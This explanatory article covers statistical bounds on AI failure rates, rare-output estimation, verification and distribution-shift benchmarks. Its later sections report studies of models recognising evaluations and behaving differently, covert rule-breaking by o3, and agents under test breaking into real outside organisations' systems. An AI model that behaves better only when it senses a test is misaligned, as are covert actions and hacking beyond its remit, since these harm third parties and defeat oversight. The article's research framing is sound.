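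The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of tests of this length would find a failure. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. The guarantee also no longer holds if a developer keeps running tests until one finds no failures. If a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes without a failure. Researchers should therefore report every attempt and restart the count for each new version, unless they have good reason to think that the change doesn't matter.

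A failure during the test doesn't have to end the project. The bound is about 4.7/n with one failure in n trials, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. A plan that allows for one or two failures is more realistic than one that assumes none.

The trials have to be independent samples of the situations in the claim. Running 100 tasks 30 times each gives 3,000 runs but samples only 100 tasks, so for new tasks the 3/n bound on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. The repeated runs do measure how consistently the system handles the same task. If a checker catches only a fraction d of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so missing half of them doubles it.

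Here is how the rule works out for three example claims:

| | Driverless taxi | Payment agent | Pneumonia detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | Surface streets in five named areas | Refunds under $200 in one company's software, unsupervised | Next year's patients at one hospital |
| Failure | Someone dies in a crash | Money goes to the wrong person | The detector misses a case of pneumonia |
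| Highest acceptable rate | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 1 per 10,000 refunds | 5% of pneumonia cases |
| Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence | 275 million miles | 30,000 refunds | 59 pneumonia cases |

Only pneumonia cases count towards the 59 the test needs, so the total number of images depends on how common pneumonia is. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, finding 59 cases would take about 170 images, while at the NIH rate of 1.2% it would take about 4,900. Zech and colleagues' outside test set from Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Even a detector that caught all 39 could have a miss rate of up to 7.4%.

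### 275 million miles

The mileage in the table comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If we treat each mile as an independent trial, the rule of three gives 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

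That would only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, enough for about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test of 5 billion miles would have an even chance of showing that they are safer, and a test of 11 billion miles would have an 80% chance. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars are no worse than people, and 161 million miles would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

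A zero-failure test is also hard for good systems to pass. A fleet five times safer than human drivers would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles. Its chance of no deaths over that distance is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, so it would fail the test almost half the time.

When Kalra and Paddock made these calculations, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million.

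Waymo has driven nearly the 275 million miles that RAND's test requires if there are no deaths, but it hasn't passed the test. Understanding AI describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. Another car then struck the rider, who died in hospital. If that death counts, as it would in the national figures, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and a second death would raise it to about 578 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo advises against using it, and doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a difference in the death rate.

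The evidence on serious injuries is much better. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The benchmark would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap that large. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and independent researchers have also found fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, however, the same researchers found a crash rate 4% higher than for human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026).

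A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely if the two rise and fall together for driverless cars as they do for human drivers. That is plausible but unproven. A driverless car might almost never make ordinary mistakes and still have a rare fault that causes deaths.

Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software and hardware. Clubic reports that the company added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it could drive another 275 million miles in about 16 months, if it left the software unchanged for that long, but 11 billion miles would take 55 years.

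The miles are also not fully independent. Understanding AI reports that in early April 2026, Apollo Go's taxis appeared to shut down across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have resulted. Cars that share software or a central server can all fail together. For a fault like that, a thousand cars driving for a day are closer to one trial than to a thousand. A hundred days without such a shutdown would put an upper bound of about 3% per day on its rate, however many cars were on the road.

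### When use differs from testing

Lorenzo Strigini, who has worked on software reliability for decades, agrees with RAND's conclusion but points out that the argument assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Derek Jones (2025) quotes him in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list. If the system stays the same but the mix of situations changes, a weaker bound may still hold.

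Suppose we divide the possible situations into kinds. For each kind s, let t(s) be its share of tests, u(s) its share of use, and e(s) the probability that the system fails in it. The failure rate in testing is the sum of t(s) × e(s), and the failure rate in use is the sum of u(s) × e(s). If no kind is more than c times as frequent in use as in testing, then u(s) ≤ c × t(s) for every s, so the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. For example, if c is 50 and the failure rate in testing is 0.1%, the failure rate in use is at most 5%.

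A system can reach that limit. Suppose a car always fails in thick fog and never fails otherwise. If thick fog makes up 0.1% of the tests and 5% of the driving, the failure rate rises from 0.1% in testing to 5% on the road.

For rare failures, this bound is often more useful than the earlier rule that moving a share p of the cases adds at most p to the error rate. Suppose the tested error rate is one in a million and no situation becomes more than twice as frequent in use. The error rate in use is then at most two in a million. Up to half of the cases may have moved, so under the earlier rule, the error rate could be as high as about 50%.

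Combined with the rule of three, the bound after a clean test is 3c/n. The number of failure-free trials therefore grows in proportion to c:

| Required failure rate in use | Same mix as in testing (c = 1) | c = 10 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million | 150 million |

This calculation requires e(s) to be the same in testing and in use, which depends on how the researcher divides up the situations. The category "driving at night" is too broad if all the test roads had streetlights. Narrower categories make the assumption more believable, but they leave fewer tests in each category, so the largest ratio c tends to rise. Someone also has to estimate c from records of actual use. Waymo deals with a related problem by publishing its mileage for small areas of the map and weighting the human crash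 rates to match where its cars drive.

If a situation was never part of the tests, c is infinite and no bound follows, because the system might fail in it every time. But a researcher can sometimes limit untested situations to at most a share v of use. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the tested rate, plus v. In the example with c = 50, allowing 1% of untested situations raises the bound from 5% to 6%. For an agent that has just received a new tool, v is the share of tasks in which it uses that tool. So the choice of test situations can matter more than the number of tests.

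One way to keep v small is to have the system stop when it leaves its domain. But stopping can also cause failures, as the stopped Waymo on US 101 shows, and those have to be counted in the reliability claim too.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli described it for software such as aircraft control programs in "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software". A common target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation is one per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, which is about 340,000 years with one copy of the system or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

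Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not solve the problem, because nobody could establish by testing that redundant programs fail independently. Joint failures are as rare as the failures the engineers were trying to measure. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the system fails only if all three fail together. If their failures are independent, this happens once in a billion hours. But if one failure in 10,000 has a cause that affects all three, such as a mistake in their shared specification, the system fails once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate. The same objection applies to using one AI model to check another, especially if they learned from much of the same data.

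Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems". They considered an observer who has seen a system run for t hours without failing and has no other evidence about it. If the observer thought every failure rate equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the system will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. By the same reasoning, an agent that has completed 100 tasks without a failure has about a 10% chance of completing the next 900 without one.

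Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic. That reason might come from the design, experience with similar systems, or simulation. Waymo's researchers, for example, simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation like this provides useful evidence without endangering anyone, but it depends on the simulator being accurate and on past crashes resembling those that driverless cars will face. A claim of one failure in a billion would rest almost entirely on assumptions of this kind. Testing could reveal that a system was much worse than claimed, but it couldn't confirm the claimed rate.

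### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

With a language model, unlike a car, researchers can sometimes measure the chance of a failure that didn't occur. The model usually chooses each piece of its answer at random, according to probabilities it calculates. Researchers who can read those probabilities can learn, for example, that a harmful answer had a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this to predict failures at a larger scale than they test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. A sample of 1,000 queries shows roughly what the worst query in 1,000 looks like, and they use the growth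 trend to predict the worst in 100,000.

The researchers define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions −ln Q(n) falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001. Then −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.89, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 0.02. In practice, they fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

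To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Using Anthropic models from 2024, they made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones. The tail method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This difference is important because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

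A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 is still more informative than the rule of three. After 1,000 answers without a failure, that rule allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or up to 300 failures in 100,000 answers. This bound doesn't distinguish a model that would fail 300 times from one that would never fail. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more accurate when they predicted how often queries would exceed a fixed probability, with average errors of a factor of six or seven.

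The total risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is more than 99%.

The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The researchers did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or when attackers learn from the model's refusals. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while companies' models answer billions of queries. The method also depends on the ten highest probabilities, so it can miss a dangerous group of queries too rare to appear in the sample.

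*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the narrower problem of estimating how likely a model is to give one particular token (a word or part of a word) the highest score when its inputs come from a precisely defined distribution. Ordinary sampling, which counts how often this happens in n random inputs, fails when the probability is far below 1/n, because the count is almost always zero whether the true value is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

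They compared two kinds of method on small language models. In importance sampling, researchers search for inputs that produce the rare token, draw them more often than they would naturally occur, and give each one less weight to compensate. If a kind of input normally occurs once in a million draws but the researchers draw it once in ten, each draw counts as only 1/100,000 of an occurrence. In activation extrapolation, researchers record the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output the rare token. This method can assign a probability to an output without finding any input that causes it.

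Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. But importance sampling can badly underestimate the risk if the search misses a whole group of dangerous inputs. Activation extrapolation doesn't need the search to succeed, but its fitted distribution has to remain accurate far from the data, where nobody has checked it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸, for instance, a researcher could find a score that one input in ten exceeds, then a higher score that one in ten of those exceeds, and so on for eight stages. With 1,000 samples per stage, this takes 8,000 samples instead of hundreds of millions. But the errors multiply along with the probabilities,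 so if the estimate at every stage is 20% too high, the final estimate is more than four times the true value.

The paper also proposes a way of scoring the estimates, because an underestimate can hide a real danger and an overestimate wastes an auditor's time. These methods are still far from supporting a practical claim about an agent. Whether an agent deletes the wrong files depends on many tokens and on the state of a computer, so it is harder to define exactly than whether the next token is X. The estimate also applies only to the chosen distribution of inputs, so a shift in the inputs undermines it just as it undermines a bound from testing.

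### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification would avoid sampling. If a verifier proves that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in a set, the failure rate on that set is zero.

Verification is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. A common type of unit in a neural network outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the verifier can't rule out either case in advance, it may have to consider both. Thirty such units can produce up to 2³⁰ combinations, which is about a billion. Modern verifiers calculate limits on the output that eliminate many combinations at once, and split only the cases that remain. In the worst case, the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of splits.

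Researchers test the leading methods on handwritten digits and on pictures 32 or 64 pixels across. The National Academies report that precise methods struggle with even small versions of ResNet, a standard type of image classifier, on the harder of these image sets. Handling a network such as VGG-16 on full-sized photographs, with every pixel free to vary, would require methods that use memory much more efficiently. VGG-16, from 2014, has about 138 million adjustable numbers. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. The committee concludes that existing methods cannot be scaled up to give meaningful safety guarantees for models like GPT-3.

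Another obstacle besides size is that proving a classifier's answer stays the same under small pixel changes doesn't show that the answer was right. For shifts such as a change in the weather, the committee suggests training a second model to generate the variations and then verifying the classifier against them. The guarantee would then depend on whether the generated variations, such as snow, look realistic.

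Even a perfect proof covers only a specified set of inputs. If a fraction v of the inputs a system receives in use falls outside that set, its failure rate in use can be as high as v, so someone has to measure v.

Verification is more practical when it doesn't involve the neural network. A company could place a short conventional program between its payment agent and the bank that rejects any refund above $200. Engineers can check such a program completely. The agent could still send money to the wrong person, but no single refund would exceed $200, whatever situation the agent was in.

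## Building tests of unfamiliar situations

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the situations it contains, so researchers studying unfamiliar situations have to include some in the test. They can find some in existing data and create others by altering a known task or inventing a new situation.

### Holding out a place or a period

Zech and colleagues built their test from existing data by keeping the Indiana X-rays out of training. The best-known collection of such tests is "WILDS", ten data sets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. In one, a classifier learns to find tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals and is tested on images from another hospital. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 93% on new images from the training hospitals and about 70% on images from the other one. In another data set,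 a classifier learns to identify land use from satellite images taken before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy on the later images was 53% overall but only 32% in Africa.

The shifts in such a test are real, so researchers don't have to guess what might change. But many things change together, and a low score may only mean that the new cases are harder. Researchers can check this by training a second model on data from the test hospital. If that model also gets 70%, the low score comes from harder images rather than the shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues made comparisons of this kind.

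To test a claim that a detector works in at least 95% of hospitals, each hospital counts as one trial, however many images it supplies. Reaching 95% confidence requires 59 randomly chosen hospitals without a failure, by the same arithmetic used earlier for pneumonia cases. Most studies include only a handful of hospitals. Researchers who repeatedly adjust their model to do better on the same held-out hospital also end up fitting the model to that hospital.

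No single collection has replaced WILDS. The WILDS method depends on knowing what data the model was trained on, and many image models are now first trained on pictures from across the internet, which may include some from the held-out region or year. Some researchers collect new test data by repeating the original procedure, as one group did for the image collection ImageNet. Much of the newer work on robots and agents creates the shift deliberately.

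Biologists still often rely on ordinary held-out data. Researchers generally compare vision models for tasks such as recognising species by their error rate on an unseen part of the test data. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that misleading claims of transferability obscure how well models perform. The University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think* reports a warning that people often don't notice a model's failure until it has done extensive damage. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray advise against using benchmarks to estimate general performance, and recommend testing a model in the specific use it is meant for.

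Their article argues a position, so it doesn't establish how common such failures are. The advice is sound for an ecologist who wants to count animals in one forest, but a developer whose model will be used in a hundred forests needs to test it on a random sample of them, as with the hospitals.

### Changing one thing in a known task

To make a controlled change, a researcher takes a task the system can already do, alters one feature and tests the system again. Because everything else stays the same, the researcher can attribute a lower score to that feature, which was not possible with the Indiana test.

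*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents under three kinds of change. The first makes tools time out or return errors. The second changes the agent's surroundings but not their meaning, for instance by reordering the fields in a database's reply or writing dates in another format. The third rewords the instructions, so that "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan". The score for each kind of change is the agent's accuracy with the change divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 60 when tools fail scores 0.75.

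Dividing an agent's accuracy after the change by its accuracy before separates robustness from skill, so an agent that falls from 40 tasks to 30 scores 0.75, the same as one that falls from 80 to 60. But the ratio can hide failures. If an agent completes only tasks 1 to 50 before the change and only tasks 51 to 100 after it, the ratio is 1, even though the agent now fails every task it used to complete. Comparing the results task by task would reveal this. Agents also vary from run to run, so each task needs several runs under both conditions.

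*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) makes controlled changes to LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for robots, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. The programs that control the robot arm, called policies, turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many succeed in more than 90% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks. But policies still made the grasping movement after the researchers removed the target object, and they moved in nearly the same way when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the policies memorised the tasks.

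One study tested 17 policies with 22 changes made before the robot starts, such as a different camera angle, a different starting position or an obstacle in the way. The changes lowered the range of success rates from 63.8–98.5% to 33.9–71.2%, an average fall of about 32 percentage points. Success rates for two policies designed for robustness fell by 33 and 35 points, no less than the average.

These averages give each change about the same weight, however often it would occur in use. The policy π0.5 succeeded 93.3% of the time whether the instruction was the original or a reworded one, but one change to how the robot's movements are carried out reduced its success to 0.8%. Its overall score of 66.7% therefore does not predict how often any real robot would succeed. For that, a buyer would have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in their own workplace, as in the previous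 section.

A controlled change is also useful only if the altered task is still possible and has the same right answer. People reviewed every altered task in LIBERO-Pro2.0 six times, watching two runs each time, for a total of 19,776 videos. They removed the combinations that didn't work. All of those runs used π0.5, one of the 17 policies under test. If reviewers found it easier to approve tasks that π0.5 could do, the final set would favour π0.5.

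### Changes that come in the middle of a task

A robot that can work around an obstacle it saw at the start may still fail when someone puts one in its way later. The other 20 changes in LIBERO-Pro2.0 happen after the robot has started moving. An object shifts, a camera fails, or the robot drops what it was holding and has to recover. LIBERO-Pro2.0 triggers each change based on what has happened so far in that run, so a change can come just as the arm reaches a certain stage of the task.

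Success rates under these changes ranged from 35.3% to 81.8%, with an average fall of 26.5 points. The ranking of the policies also changed. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 on the ordinary tasks (97.8% vs. 93.3%), but less often when conditions changed during the task (70.1% vs. 73.8%).

A similar change can have very different effects depending on whether it happens before or during a task. LingBot-VA, the best policy on ordinary tasks, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where it had to put the object was changed before the task began, and 29.2% when that place changed during the task. It succeeded only 6.3% of the time when the camera was changed before the task began, but 60.8% when the camera changed during the task. One possible reason for the higher score is that the robot had already done part of the work with the familiar view. If so, the score depends on when the change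 happens, and a careful test would vary the timing.

The benchmark tests policies on variations of eight tasks, so it gives better evidence about how they handle the changes than about how they handle new tasks. It also stops being a test of unfamiliar changes for any policy trained on the 39,390 examples its makers published, which show robots and people dealing with these kinds of change in other tasks. That training may make the policy more useful, but its score will then measure how well it handles familiar changes in new tasks.

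### Novelty hidden from the developers

Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California calls this problem benchmark overfitting. When developers know what is in a test, they design their systems for it, whether or not they mean to. In *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Cohen describes the remedy that Kejriwal and his coauthors proposed in "Challenges, Evaluation, and Opportunities for Open World Learning" (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024). One team should build the system, and another should design the test without telling the builders what is in it. Kejriwal compares this to blind trials in medicine and wants funders such as the NSF to require plans for robustness in grant proposals.

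Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for such tests in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They claim that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to a future that differs in kind from the past. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, which people can put a probability on, from uncertainty, which they can't. A list of 42 published changes covers only the kinds of change that its writers thought of.

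The largest attempt to hide novelty from developers was DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the call for proposals, defines novelty as "situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". On this definition, novelty depends on what the designers assumed, not on how often a situation occurs. For example, a rare emergency is not novel if they planned for it. Whether a situation is out-of-distribution depends instead on the training data.

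DARPA complained that in earlier research, the people who built a system had often invented the novel situations they tested it on. It planned to pay some teams to each write software that generates novel situations in one domain, and other teams to build agents that would be tested in those situations. It preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that picked from a long prepared list. A government team would check the results and run a final test on a military application.

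*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme had ten teams of agent designers and six teams of evaluators, with a firewall between them. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, the shooting game ViZDoom and image recognition. By the end, each agent had to work in three of these domains as well as the military one, which made it harder to tune an agent to a single game.

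The teams sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. A new object might be a board with extra columns, and a new relation might be rooks and bishops that have swapped places. In a new interaction, a player who captures a piece would also lose one of their own. In a changed environment, all the pieces would move forward one square every three turns. The remaining types are new opponents, actions, goals and events.

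In each trial, the agent and a baseline agent with no means of handling novelty first practised on the ordinary version of the game. Both then played a series of games. At a point the agent's designers didn't know, the evaluators introduced one novelty, which stayed for the rest of the series. The evaluators repeated the trial many times, introducing the novelty at different points.

The evaluators scored detection separately from recovery. A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent reported novelty after the change and had not reported any before it, so a single early false alarm ruled out a correct detection in that trial. If an agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each ordinary game and the change comes after 50 games, the chance of reaching the change without one is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Even an agent that then noticed every change could not score higher than that.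 The evaluators also counted how many games passed before detection, but only in correctly detected trials. An agent that noticed only the obvious changes could therefore look faster than one that noticed subtle ones too.

To measure recovery, the evaluators divided the agent's performance after the change by the baseline agent's performance before it. They also calculated the agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change, where 0.5 meant that they did equally well. They calculated this share for all the games after the change, and separately for the first 10% and the last 10% to show whether the agent improved with experience.

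Agents score higher on these measures if they are good at the ordinary game. Suppose the baseline agent wins 40% of ordinary games, and a second agent wins 76% before a change and 60% after it. The second agent's recovery score is 60/40, or 1.5, even though its win rate fell by 16 percentage points and it may not have adapted at all. A researcher who uses this method should also compare each agent with its own performance before the change.

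Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report one of the evaluations from the agent designers' side. Their Monopoly agent played 100 games per trial against three baseline players. It won 76.5% of ordinary games, while the next best team's agent won 63.6%. The evaluators gave them the results below but did not tell them what the novelties were.

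| Novelty in Monopoly | Correctly detected | Best other team | Games won | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| New kinds, medium | 47% | 20% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| New kinds, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Changed values such as rents, easy | 90% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Changed values, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
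| Changed values, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Changed layout or colour groups, easy | 52% | 3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Changed layout, medium | 32% | 13% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Changed layout, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent did worst with new kinds of object or action. It won 28.9% of those games, and each of four equal players would win 25%, so it had lost nearly all its advantage. It did much better when only values changed, because it chose moves with a formula that took the current rents, prices and odds as inputs, and it updated them as it played. Its designers had also prepared for extra dice, dice with more sides and loaded dice. They didn't know which novelties would come, but they could guess many. By the end of the programme, all the teams also knew the eight types. SAIL-ON therefore tested unknown examples of partly known types, which is easier than facing a type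 that neither the testers nor the teams have thought of.

The table also shows why detection and recovery need separate scores. With the hard layout changes, the agent correctly detected only 32% of the novelties, yet it won more games than in ordinary play. Holder and colleagues report the same pattern across the programme. Some agents coped without adapting because their strategy didn't depend on the details that changed. Agents that could describe the novelty were not much better at adapting to it than agents that couldn't.

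Kejriwal and his coauthors propose three increasingly difficult levels of open-world learning: detecting the unexpected event, characterising it, and adapting to it in real time. The SAIL-ON results suggest that these abilities are partly separate. An agent can pass a test of adaptation while failing tests of detection and characterisation. That may be good enough in Monopoly, but in a hospital someone also needs to know that conditions have changed.

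The evaluators could not reliably judge in advance how hard a novelty would be. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent did best on the hard layout changes, out of three difficulty levels, and a medium change in values made the game much easier for it. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is still no clear way to measure difficulty beforehand. Without one, a low score after a change may come from the novelty or just from a harder game. One point of comparison is how people do on the same novelties, and in a version of Angry Birds they still did better than the AI agents.

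Secrecy also makes it hard for peer reviewers to check the results. A programme could reduce this problem by publishing each novelty after its last use, but it would then have to keep inventing new ones. The agents in SAIL-ON mostly combined planning, learned models and hand-written rules, so its scores are weak evidence of how agents built on current language models would perform. The SAIL-ON procedure is still the best worked example for planning a hidden test.

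### What is unfamiliar to a language model

The evaluators in SAIL-ON knew what the agents had practised on, but outsiders who test a leading language model usually don't know what it was trained on. Its developer has used a large part of the internet and other material that it doesn't disclose, so a question that looks strange to the tester may have appeared on a forum years ago. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish their training data, and researchers can search it for similar text. They still need a measure of similarity, since almost every new sentence resembles something in a collection that large.

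For other models, researchers use substitutes:

| Substitute | What is new | What may be familiar | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cut-off | The facts | The type of question | Handling changed facts |
| Invented rules or languages | The particular rules | Their parts and the puzzle format | Learning from instructions or experience |
| Situations absent from later training | The situation, as far as later training goes | Anything in the original data | Whether trained behaviour carries over |

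Events after a model's training cut-off are the easiest to use. A mathematics contest held last week cannot have been in the training data of a model released last year. But its problems were probably written in the same style as those of earlier contests, so the test guards against memorised answers but isn't very unfamiliar. A model can also get the answers after its stated cut-off if the developer updates it or if it has a search tool. Each new model also makes the old questions useless, so someone has to keep writing more.

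Tests with invented rules are further from the training data. "Reasoning or Reciting?", by Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2023), changed the assumptions behind familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base nine instead of base ten. GPT-4 did much worse in base nine. The researchers included simpler questions to check that the model had understood the changed rule, which helps separate a failure to follow the rule from a failure to understand the question. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the paired design is still useful. The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out the rules, are a newer example. No such test can prove that the rules are new to the model in every respect. A system that learns an invented game quickly may also still mishandle an unusual refund request.

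The last substitute is to test a situation that is missing from the later stage of a model's training, whether or not it appeared earlier. Developers first train a language model on a huge mass of text, then on much smaller sets of examples to make it, say, refuse dangerous requests. A researcher can carry out that later stage on an openly available model and control exactly what goes into it. For instance, the examples could show refusals only in English, and the test could make the same requests in French. The original text contained plenty of French, so the test measures whether refusing carries over to a language absent from the later training. For research on cautious behaviour, that is often the more useful thing to know. The result may depend on the original model, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with several.

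### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also recognize when it is being tested and behave differently than it does in real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The change from testing to real use is then a distribution shift, and an ordinary test can't measure its effect because the model is being tested in every case.

In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They had models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts, a mix of both, from 61 data sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and a simple human baseline reached 0.92. Both models and people recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of chat.

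Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked, without being asked, that it might be in a test. The model may have recognised tests more often than this, because it can recognise one without writing that down.

In "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025), OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that the model's awareness of being tested lowered the rate, and lack of awareness raised it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests more often, and the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4%.

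The problem soon limited what outside testers could conclude. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in early testing. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo thought the results would provide little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

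Recognising tests can make a model look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never fails in those, but otherwise behaves as it does in real use. The failure rate in the test is then (1 − r) times the real one. If r is 90%, a real failure rate of 5% looks like 0.5%, and n trials without a failure limit the real rate only to 3/((1 − r)n), or 30/n. Nobody knows r, so a careful researcher would give the bound for several values of it. Recognition matters most for behaviour that a model can easily change, such as breaking a rule, and doesn't help with tasks it can't do, such as adding in base nine.

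Researchers can also lower r by building tests from records of real use or by giving the system real work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving systems a small number of long, messy real-world tasks and having people analyse the results closely. These evaluations would complement benchmarks, which favour tasks that are precisely specified, automatically graded and cheap to run. They think this preference can make benchmark scores overstate or understate how well systems do in use. An open-world evaluation can uncover problems that nobody had thought to score, but it has too few tasks to show that the failure rate is low. After five tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 45%.

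### When a test reaches real systems

Realistic tests can also cause harm. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The designers had meant to measure how well the agents could attack targets set up for the tests, not real companies, and the scoring rules didn't cover what an agent should do if it found a way to reach a real company.

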